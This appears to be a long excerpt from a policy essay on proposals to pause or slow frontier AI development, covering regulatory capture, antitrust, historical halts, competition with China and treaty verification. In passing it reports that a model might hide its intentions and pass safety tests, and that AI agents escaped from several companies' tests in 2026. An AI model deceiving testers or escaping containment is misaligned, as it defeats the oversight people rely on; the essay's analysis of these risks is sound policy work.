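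Sacks is right about fixed costs, but his second point doesn't apply to most of the plan, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic had published specific thresholds in June. Chen (2026), in an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that its framework would apply to a company only if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also had either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. A firm that adapts a small model for its accounts department would not be audited. Chen counts five companies that qualify today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

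Chen nevertheless thinks the rules would make it expensive for latecomers to enter the market. A company with exactly $500 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on the hypothetical $50 million audit. The exemption might also not last, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and customise. If Congress acted on that worry, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

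Sacks had gone further in September, when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). It would have been odd for Anthropic to stage this, since Coxon harshly criticized both Anthropic and OpenAI when he left.

Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union has also chosen strict liability, with rules that start on 9 December 2026. Large companies would find liability harder to turn to their advantage than an approval system, because they have more to lose in court. Small companies have less to lose, so liability does little to restrain them. A start-up with $5 million in assets can't pay for $1 billion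 of damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Amodei wants liability as well, so he and Sacks disagree only about whether it is enough.

Huddleston (2026), of the Cato Institute, also opposes shutting down innovation. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* argues that people have found better ways to balance the risks of technology against its benefits. Unlike Sacks's objection, hers does not depend on whether AI executives are sincere or who profits from the rules, but it would fail if the danger were much greater than she thinks.

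Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, distrusts Amodei's plan for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he says and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, and that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had.

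Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits at the next desk, has the same skills and earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

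Karpf is less convincing when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and the November one says only a legal mandate can make everyone comply. Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators now looks better founded. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the money did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

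Sacks and Karpf both think Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, but Sacks concludes that the government should leave the pace of development to the companies, while Karpf wants officials to regulate them more firmly. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more under its existing powers. Someone who accepts everything Karpf says about Amodei could still support a pause if someone other than Amodei wrote its terms.

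### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic has a lot to protect. Karpf describes it as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. It went public on 19 November 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press. Eleven days later, Amodei published his plan for legislation. Parekh notes that the shares, which had dipped below the offer price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. That rise added over $100 billion to the value of a company worth more than $1.5 trillion.

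Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company. They may have thought it would keep competitors out, as Sacks does, but they may equally have thought that Congress would never pass it or that a 14-day wait would do the company little harm. Other companies' share prices would be more informative, because if investors expected the plan to keep competitors out, news of it should raise the value of all the large AI companies and lower that of smaller challengers.

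Under the rules, the government could block Anthropic's next model, and the waiting period would delay the company's research. How often Anthropic had to wait would depend on how the law defined a much more capable model. If the standard is the best model in the industry, mainly the leader would have to wait, and followers could catch up without waiting. If the standard is the same company's earlier models, every company would have to wait, and the leader would keep more of its lead. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cynic could cite this as evidence of self-interest, but Amodei also needed to persuade competitors to join.

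The best evidence of self-interest is the draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Chen points out that no publicly known AI incident would have met the standard.

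In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argues that the draft might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today. It seems to him that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft merely put the June proposals into legal form. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates reacted furiously and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. By the end of November, Amodei was saying that federal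 law should mostly set a minimum and that the government should be able to stop a training run even without an imminent danger.

This looks like self-interest, but of a different kind from the one Sacks describes. He accuses Anthropic of wanting expensive rules that small companies can't afford, whereas the draft would have given all the large companies a lenient federal rule and shielded them from stricter ones. The draft's narrow grounds and its use of a judge also have an innocent explanation. The government had withdrawn two of Anthropic's models in June without publishing its reasons, and any company that had been through that might want a court involved. The override of state laws is harder to explain this way, because no state had done anything similar.

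### Which companies are for it and which against

Before the heads of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace in September, three of them, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but not on Washington's role. The disagreement persisted. Parekh observes that OpenAI's proposal of 30 November calls for shared limits on AI capсability but specifies no government role or enforcement. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation".

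Zuckerberg and Huang opposed new rules. Meta was behind the leaders, and a compute limit would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. So the companies mostly lined up as Stigler would have predicted, with the leaders in favour of limits and a follower and a supplier against. But opponents also have money at stake, so anyone who doubts Anthropic's case for regulation because of its profits should doubt Nvidia's case against it for the same reason.

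OpenAI's support counts against the narrower charge that the rules would help only Anthropic, because OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor and would then be expected to object. But its support is consistent with the charge that the rules would help all the large companies at the expense of everyone else.

Some employees want stricter limits than their employers do. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Many of these people presumably own shares, and a complete stop would cost them far more than an audit rule.

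The industry has also had little success with regulatory capture. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, no new law had passed. Stigler's theory assumes that politicians want what the industry has to offer, but Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers increasingly regard AI leaders as a political liability.

### Why a self-interested proposal can still be sound

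A ban on Sunday liquor sales may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers voted for it. Legislators therefore have to estimate a rule's effects, and its supporters' motives are only a reason to check the details carefully.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit rule kept out enough competitors that customers paid $20 billion a year more for AI. If the rule also lowered the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, it would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year and be worth having. Congress should still look for a way to prevent the same harm for less, perhaps by paying for small companies' audits. If the rule lowered the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year and mainly enrich the incumbents.

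Sacks complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn points out in reply that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This answers the fear that rules would kill the industry, but not the fear that the leading companies would capture the regulator, since existing airlines could do well under a regulator that let no new ones in.

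Outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from its endorsement of regulation, because both sincere and cynical companies would give one. Suppose a sincere leader would endorse an audit rule 90% of the time and a cynical one 80% of the time. An observer who initially put the chance of cynicism at 50% should lower it only to 47% after seeing the endorsement. Proposing an exemption for start-ups is a little more informative, though a cynical company might do so to reduce political opposition while start-ups were no threat.

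A company's response to rules that burden it more than its competitors would be more revealing. For Anthropic, such rules might include a fixed compute limit, evaluators whom the government chooses and pays, or a waiting period that applies only to the leader. Private drafts are better evidence than public essays because nobody writes them to impress the public, so the October draft counts against Anthropic more than either of Amodei's essays counts in its favour. The revised bill will be another test. Anthropic's behaviour if it falls behind will also be a test, because a leader that wanted only to protect its position would lose interest in slowing everyone down once another company was ahead.

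### When rivals agree to slow down

The simplest way to slow frontier AI development would be for the leading companies to agree to it among themselves, but in the United States that might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements between competitors to limit what they produce especially harshly. Anyone who loses money because of such an agreement can sue for three times the loss.

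Suppose two companies each plan to spend $20 billion on a new model, mostly to take customers from each other. If they agree to wait a year, each postpones spending $20 billion, and their customers keep using older models. They might do this to prevent a catastrophe or to raise their profits, and an outsider couldn't tell which. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. Their agreement was bad for public health, whereas a slowdown in AI might protect it, but in both cases rivals promise each other not to improve their products too fast.

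A safety motive is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says the companies should stop pretending that they need antitrust law "suspended" so they can "form a cartel". The article has a point, since OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to slow down in 2026 without an antitrust exemption, but neither could count on its rivals to follow.

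Companies may also lobby together. American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government, even for a law that would hurt competitors, so hundreds of employees from rival companies could ask Washington for a way to slow down. If Congress then ordered a slowdown, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal. A narrower solution would be an antitrust exemption that let them agree, under official supervision, on safety tests and the pace of training, but not on prices or customers. Either way, antitrust law leads people who want a coordinated pause to rely on government power, which again raises the worries about officials' discretion.

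### Are pause campaigns bad politics for safety?

Anton Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* (spring 2026) that people who fear an AI catastrophe should oppose a pause even if they are right about the danger. His argument resembles Yandle's, except that the safety campaigners' dangerous allies are other critics of AI. Groups that worry more about jobs or the environment have bigger lobbies, so they would decide the details of a pause, and the resulting pause would make headlines without making AI much safer.

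Leicht also doubts that a pause could get enough votes. Sanders on the left and Hawley on the right have agreed before, for instance on capping credit-card interest, and little came of it. Leicht expects moderates to avoid an idea that comes from both extremes. Politicians who want a milder AI rule could also attack the pause to show that they are not against technology, so the campaign might leave safety advocates with fewer allies.

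He reports pause advocates' replies. Radical proposals can widen the range of policies that people take seriously (the Overton window) and make moderate reformers look reasonable by comparison. A plan that can't pass today may be ready when an accident changes people's minds. And someone who expects disaster by default would prefer any movement to none.

Leicht answers that a radical wing helps only if moderates share its goals. He says Senator Slotkin's proposal at the time did not seem to be about the same concerns. A weakened climate law still cuts some carbon, but he thinks a weakened pause could backfire by driving AI development abroad. He would begin with transparency and whistleblower protections, then build independent assessment of AI companies, and make targeted rules only once the assessors had found what was going wrong.

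Events since then have weakened part of Leicht's case. By December, Slotkin was calling for an immediate pause herself, and the heads of the leading companies had endorsed pacing, the kind of milder alternative he had said was missing. The pause campaign doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Hugging Face attack came in between, but advocates had said an accident would make people listen.

The November elections are harder to interpret. Stanton reports that voters showed they were "unhappy about AI", and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who wanted tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. So opposition to AI wins votes more easily than Leicht expected. But these candidates campaigned on data centres, not on the danger of losing control of AI, and Leicht had warned that the safety campaigners'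 concerns would be dropped first.

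## Would a temporary pause end?

People who join a pause campaign to protect jobs or stop data centres may want the pause to continue after AI researchers are satisfied about safety. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett raised this worry in 2023, in the same online debate as Belrose. He thought a pause could easily become indefinite even if its first supporters wanted a short one.

### Barnett's three routes to an indefinite pause

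Barnett used "indefinite pause" to mean legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, though they might not last forever. He put the chance of such restrictions at between 10% and 50%. This estimate covers every way they could come about, so it is not the chance that a particular six-month pause would turn into a ten-year one.

Barnett describes three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments might pass a law with no end date because they fear AI as many people fear human cloning. They might keep extending a pause they meant to be temporary. Or they might regulate AI development so strictly that hardly anyone could do it. He compares this last case to American nuclear power, where new plants are legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

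Voters can spot the first route by reading the bill, but they could easily miss the third. For example, if no model could pass the reviews planned in the Sanders and Casar bill, development would remain stopped even after the pause formally ended.

Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody can strictly prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He did not think developers could prove safety to that standard in six months, and doubted they could in decades. He also thought the overhang, which grows with every year of a pause, would make people more reluctant to end it.

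### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gives a more general reason to expect emergency powers to last. According to the Hoover Institution, he argued in a 1987 book that the US government grew mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression, and never fully shrank back after any of them. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) describes five phases: normal politics, rapid expansion in a crisis, a period when the new programmes settle in, a partial retreat, and a new normal with a larger government.

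The retreat is only partial because some people have come to depend on the programmes. Officials want to keep their jobs, legislators want to please constituents, and companies want to keep their contracts. Higgs thinks people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it. People who depend on an old agency may also find new work for it. The War Finance Corporation steered money to important industries during the First World War, and after the armistice its managing director saw an opportunity in financing farm exports.

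A pause would also create groups that benefit from keeping it. The regulator would have staff and a budget, auditing firms would have steady work, and a leading AI company might be shielded from competitors. But Higgs's theory is mostly about powers and agencies, which can outlive the restrictions they were created to enforce. The United States stopped rationing food soon after the Second World War, but employers there still withhold income tax from wages, as they have since 1943. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect a permanent pause authority than a permanent pause, though agencies sometimes disappear too, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did in 1985.

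Higgs adds that the ratchet works only if the public looks to the government first in an emergency. This condition probably holds for AI, since large majorities of Americans want safety rules for it and distrust the companies.

### Who gets the blame

Voters are more likely to blame officials for a disaster than for benefits that never arrived, and this could lead officials to keep a pause in place too long.

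Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending a pause would bring benefits of $100 billion a year but might cause an accident that does $2 trillion in damage. The public gains from ending the pause if the yearly chance of the accident is below 5% (100 ÷ 2,000). But if the official who decides gets credit for only 5% of the benefits and blame for 50% of the damage, she weighs $5 billion in credit against $1 trillion in blame and will wait until the chance is below 0.5% (5 ÷ 1,000).

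Whether an official ends the pause too early or too late depends on the ratio of credit to blame. AI companies would know how much the pause was costing them, and would thank her for ending it or campaign against her if she didn't. If they raised her share of the credit to 60%, she would end the pause as soon as the chance of an accident fell below 6%, which is slightly earlier than would be best for the public. So officials' incentives make a pause too long only if the companies' lobbying influences them less than the fear of blame does.

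### Four past halts

Two halts that ended and two that lasted give a rough test of these arguments.

| Halt | Began | Condition for ending | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | An international conference assesses the hazards | Scientists agreed in February 1975 to resume under strict guidelines |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | The government adopts a policy for reviewing such research | The government lifted the halt in December 2017 |
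| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | March 2011 | Three months pass, with safety reviews in the meantime | The reactors never restarted, and Germany closed its last ones in April 2023 |
| Civil supersonic flight over the United States | April 1973 | None, though the regulator agreed to review the rule | The regulator proposed a repeal in July 2026 |

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. *Trust in Science* describes the first kind as adding new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to self-copying pieces of DNA, and the second as joining such pieces to DNA from animal viruses. Everyone complied, although many scientists protested. About seven months later, 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided that the work could continue.

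The scientists at Asilomar were able to end their halt on recombinant DNA experiments because they agreed on precautions, although they had not shown that the work was safe. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that they had few data and that some of the most notable participants objected. The guidelines issued in July 1976 matched the precautions to the suspected danger, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while others needed airlocks or bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also included a procedure for amending them, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

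Berg credits the scientists who started the halt, because they wanted to get back to work and settled the matter before lasting opposition formed. He doubts that the method would work in disputes full of economic self-interest and ethical conflict. But money was already involved in 1974, since Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium. The government committee that advised on the research lasted until 2019, more than four decades after the halt ended, which seems to fit Higgs's account.

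Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, for example to see how it might start a pandemic. In 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt lasted 38 months, but officials exempted about half of the projects they had stopped. It ended when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing each proposal, although no one had settled how dangerous the research was. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause until officials had written a stricter policy.

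Germany is Barnett's main example of a temporary measure that governments extended. Days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium that took the seven oldest reactors offline and kept an eighth shut. A safety review in May found German plants more robust than Fukushima in important respects. Parliament nevertheless voted in June to close the eight permanently and phase out the rest.

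But Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, long before Fukushima. Merkel's government weakened it only in late 2010, by giving reactors an average of 12 more years. The moratorium suspended that extension, and parliament then passed a law that largely restored the older plan. This fits Higgs's account of crises, in which politicians revive old proposals, better than it fits the idea that temporary measures lead to their own extension. The moratorium's end date did little to protect the power companies. In 2013, a court ruled that one of the shutdown orders under the moratorium had been unlawful, but by then the new law kept the reactors closed.

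The supersonic rule shows what can happen when a regulator bans something until somebody proves that it is acceptable, although the rule was never a temporary pause. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to protect people on the ground from sonic booms. In the Federal Register of 28 March 1973, it placed the burden of proof on the makers of supersonic aircraft and said there was no basis yet for setting an "acceptable" boom. It allowed test flights and agreed that it should relax any restriction that proved unnecessary.

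One commenter warned that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft without knowing whether it could ever fly over land. The FAA replied that companies would have to weigh that risk themselves. Few companies could fight the rule, because Congress had cancelled the American supersonic airliner programme in May 1971, as NASA recounts.

The US ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted for over half a century. In June 2025, Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it by 3 December 2025, but the agency published its proposal only on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the rule as still pending in late August, and the FAA aims to finish it by mid-2027. If it does, repeal will have taken about two years, even with the president in favour.

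The new rule would finally define an acceptable boom. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) sets the limit at a pressure of 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, which leaves at most a low rumble. Pilots can stay below it by choosing a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the boom away from the ground, as the company Boom Supersonic did in February 2025. Part of the evidence for the limit comes from a 1980 study of Concorde's booms, so better knowledge was not enough to end the ban. The change came only when a company also had an aircraft to fly and a president wanted it to fly.

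### Why some halts ended

Both halts that ended were tied to a task, holding a conference or writing a policy, that people could finish without proving the research safe. Ending the supersonic ban depended on someone finding an acceptable level of sonic boom, but nobody was required to look for one.

The scientists could also resume gradually, with stricter precautions for more dangerous work. Germany's parliament could have imposed new safety requirements on the oldest reactors, but a majority wanted to give up nuclear power altogether. The halts that ended also affected small fields that most voters rarely thought about, whereas nuclear power had divided Germans for decades. Four cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most, and other cases might suggest another pattern.

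AI developers would badly want to resume work after a pause, as the DNA researchers did, and they have far more money. But AI is becoming a mass political issue, as nuclear power was in Germany. Belrose expected the question of when to lift a pause to become a "highly politicized culture war issue" with little connection to the progress of safety research.

### When would AI be safe enough?

The 2025 statement on superintelligence requires broad scientific consensus before a halt to AI development can end, which is among the hardest of the proposed conditions to meet. If the Asilomar conference had needed such a consensus to end the DNA moratorium, the objectors there might have kept it going.

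A number is harder to choose for AI than for sonic booms. Suppose the government required 95% confidence that a model attempts something dangerous in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no attempt in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so testers would need about 30,000 tests without an attempt. For a limit of one in a million, they would need about 3 million. Computers could run that many, but the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that hid its intentions would pass, which was Barnett's point. Officials would also have to decide which rate was low enough. At a rate of one in a million, a company running billions of tasks would still see thousands of attempts.

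The DNA guidelines suggest a more modest condition. A pause could end once developers had adopted precautions that would limit the damage if a model turned out to be dangerous, with stricter precautions for more capable models. This would make a pause much easier to end, but only if the precautions worked. An AI agent may be harder to contain than a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, because the agent can look for a way out. In 2026, AI agents escaped from several companies' tests.

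### Could a pause end too soon?

Some people fear that commercial pressure would end an AI pause before researchers had learned enough. Scientists complained about the burden of precautions even before the DNA moratorium. At a 1973 meeting at Asilomar, Francis Black of Yale said that scientists who hoped to control cancer should "accept some risk", as quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. AI companies would lose far more from a pause than laboratories lost from the DNA moratorium. Competition has already led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause alone, and Germany's 2010 extension of its nuclear plants' operating lives shows that an industry can get a law against it weakened.

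Halts can break down without anyone deciding that the danger has passed. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed, although Barnett cites it as a moratorium that became permanent through the 1963 treaty banning above-ground tests.

A pause may also become unenforceable. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years, and he cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for computer vision every nine months. If both trends continued through a ten-year pause, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $6,000 at the end. The fall would presumably be smaller, because a pause would slow research on algorithms, but a law written for a handful of companies would eventually have to restrain thousands of people. Barnett concludes that governments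 would probably need worldwide surveillance to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. Without it, the law might stay in force while fewer and fewer people obeyed it.

### People who want a long halt

A pause that lasts for decades may be working as intended if its purpose is to ban AI until developers can show that it is safe. One of Barnett's critics wanted a moratorium to lead to permanent restrictions on any system whose safety nobody had rigorously shown. Under this proposal, researchers could keep working, and governments would allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe. The FAA reasoned similarly in 1973 when it put the burden of proof on aircraft makers. But its rule also shows the weakness of the approach, because companies have little reason to pay for evidence if they doubt that it will ever get them permission.

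Some arguments for waiting would justify almost any delay. Barnett mentions an old calculation by Bostrom that counts future generations, which Bostrom's recent models do not. By that calculation, a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

Barnett objects that the calculation assumes our distant descendants would build a future as good as the one we would build now. He argues that if human values are so fragile that a small mistake in training an AI could ruin the future, a million years of cultural change could ruin it too. This is a good objection to a million-year delay but a weak one if the pause lasts only twenty years.

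## Rival states and enforcement across borders

Even a government that could maintain a pause for decades could enforce it only on its own territory. Critics therefore object that an American pause would give China the lead in AI. This objection holds only if Chinese companies would continue development while American companies paused, and if they would then catch up. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

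Most campaigners want a mutual pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which quotes the campaign group PauseAI as saying that China must sign the treaty too. But an immediate pause like the one Senator Slotkin wants would begin before any treaty.

### Would China continue, and could it catch up?

China has shown little sign of stopping by itself. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, its commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, so the ministry's answer is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an offer on equal terms. Pressure has not stopped China either. Muhammad Amir points out that within a year of tighter American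 chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making the kind of chip they were meant to block (*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Australian Institute of International Affairs).

Catching up is harder. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and the real gap is wider because American companies have stronger unreleased models. On some tasks, though, there may be no gap. In Anthropic's June tests, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

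Whether American companies would keep their lead in research compute during a slowdown depends on how strict it is. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. If companies in both countries use half of theirs for research, American research takes up 37.5% of the world total, five times China's 7.5%. Under the strict limit that Lifland and colleagues give as an example, American companies could use only 5% of their compute for private research, or 3.75% of the world total, half of what Chinese companies would be using. Under Larsen and Dean's milder example, a cut to 19%, American companies would still use nearly twice as much as Chinese ones.

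Writers who want to slow AI disagree about whether the United States could do it alone. *America First* argues that no other country can produce a frontier model, which weakens the case for waiting for China. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a unilateral slowdown would not work. Judging by the compute figures, it is reasonable to think that a mild slowdown could work unilaterally but a long halt could not.

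Amodei fears that if the United States lost its lead to China, Chinese projects would ignore the danger of losing control of AI. Even if they kept control, he fears, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Higher scores on AI tests wouldn't be enough to build drones, which also take factories, minerals and energy. He also notices that Amodei describes AI as something that might escape human control when writing about safety, but as an obedient weapon when writing about China. If Chinese AI might escape control, China's leaders have their own reason to slow down.

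### Would an American slowdown slow China too?

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American AI development would slow China's too. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and spies can steal algorithms or whole models. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made the same argument in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

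How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work. Let L be the American lead in months, s the American pace as a fraction of its normal pace, and d the share of Chinese progress that rises and falls with American progress. If both countries would otherwise improve equally fast, the lead disappears after

L ÷ [(1 − s)(1 − d)] months.

The table assumes a lead of eight months.

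| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US | US halves its pace | US stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 8 months |
| Half | 32 months | 16 months |
| 80% | 80 months | 40 months |

If American companies stopped, Chinese developers could keep distilling the last American models for a while, so they would not slow down at once. But copying can at best bring a company level with the leader, and to overtake the leader it has to do its own research.

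There is little evidence about the share, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, which would put the share above half, but he also favours a slowdown. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies to sell models, argued in May that access to chips and distillation would largely decide whether China was still near the frontier in 2028. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) dismisses distillation as a commercial concern.

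Chinese executives have complained more about chips. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. An executive at Tencent said much the same in 2025. This suggests distillation is no substitute for compute, although a company short of chips has the most reason to copy. Some of the chips China does have are American. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that smuggling and loopholes had apparently let vast quantities of advanced American AI technology reach China. Better enforcement could therefore slow China somewhat without a pause.

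Judging by these accounts, a moderate share of China's AI progress probably depends on American work, though none of them measures that share. If so, American companies could slow down for longer than the size of their lead suggests, but China would still gain on them.

The reply also works better for some designs than for others. A halt to training would leave existing American models on sale but give Chinese companies nothing new to copy. The reply works less well for Amodei's waiting period, because that would not stop an American company from selling access to its new model. A Chinese developer with an account could distil the model, or use it for AI research, while the American company waited.

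### What an international agreement would have to inspect

Countries could avoid much of this problem by slowing down together. Inspectors would then have to check that companies use their declared chips as they say they do, for instance by rerunning parts of a training run to see whether this produces the recorded model. They would also have to make sure that nobody had hidden a data centre or a large collection of chips.

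The second job is easier than it sounds while data centres are huge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with companies' announcements and found that they did not always match. But satellite pictures can't show what the chips inside are doing.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a fictional history of the next 14 years that it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

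The two governments would first declare their large data centres, which according to Kokotajlo hold about 99% of the relevant compute. They would then install monitoring hardware, at an initial cost of less than $10 billion. The hardware would add 0.1–1% to the price of each later data centre. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Other countries with major AI projects or parts of the chip industry would join later. Each government would regulate its own companies and check on the others, so there would be no single world regulator.

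Under the proposed deal, AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when everyone would stop at models that outperform top human experts. The halt would last until researchers had solved alignment, and indefinitely if they never did. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race would start with no more compute than the old one. This promise is the hardest part to believe, because a government that has just broken the deal has little reason to destroy its own chips.

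*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) sets a target of tracking 98.5% of chips. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, meeting that target would leave 300,000 untracked. Kokotajlo says a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. That is plausible while the open projects are improving, but they would stop improving during the halt, and the secret project could catch up given enough time.

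The AI Futures Project calls its verification "trustless", meaning that neither side has to take the other's word. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a country a reason to stay in the deal once the balance of power has changed.

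The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling common in regulatory proposals, until developers could build superintelligence safely. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site. Smaller clusters pose little threat yet, because even 16 H100s running at a typical speed would take about five years to reach the treaty's ceiling.

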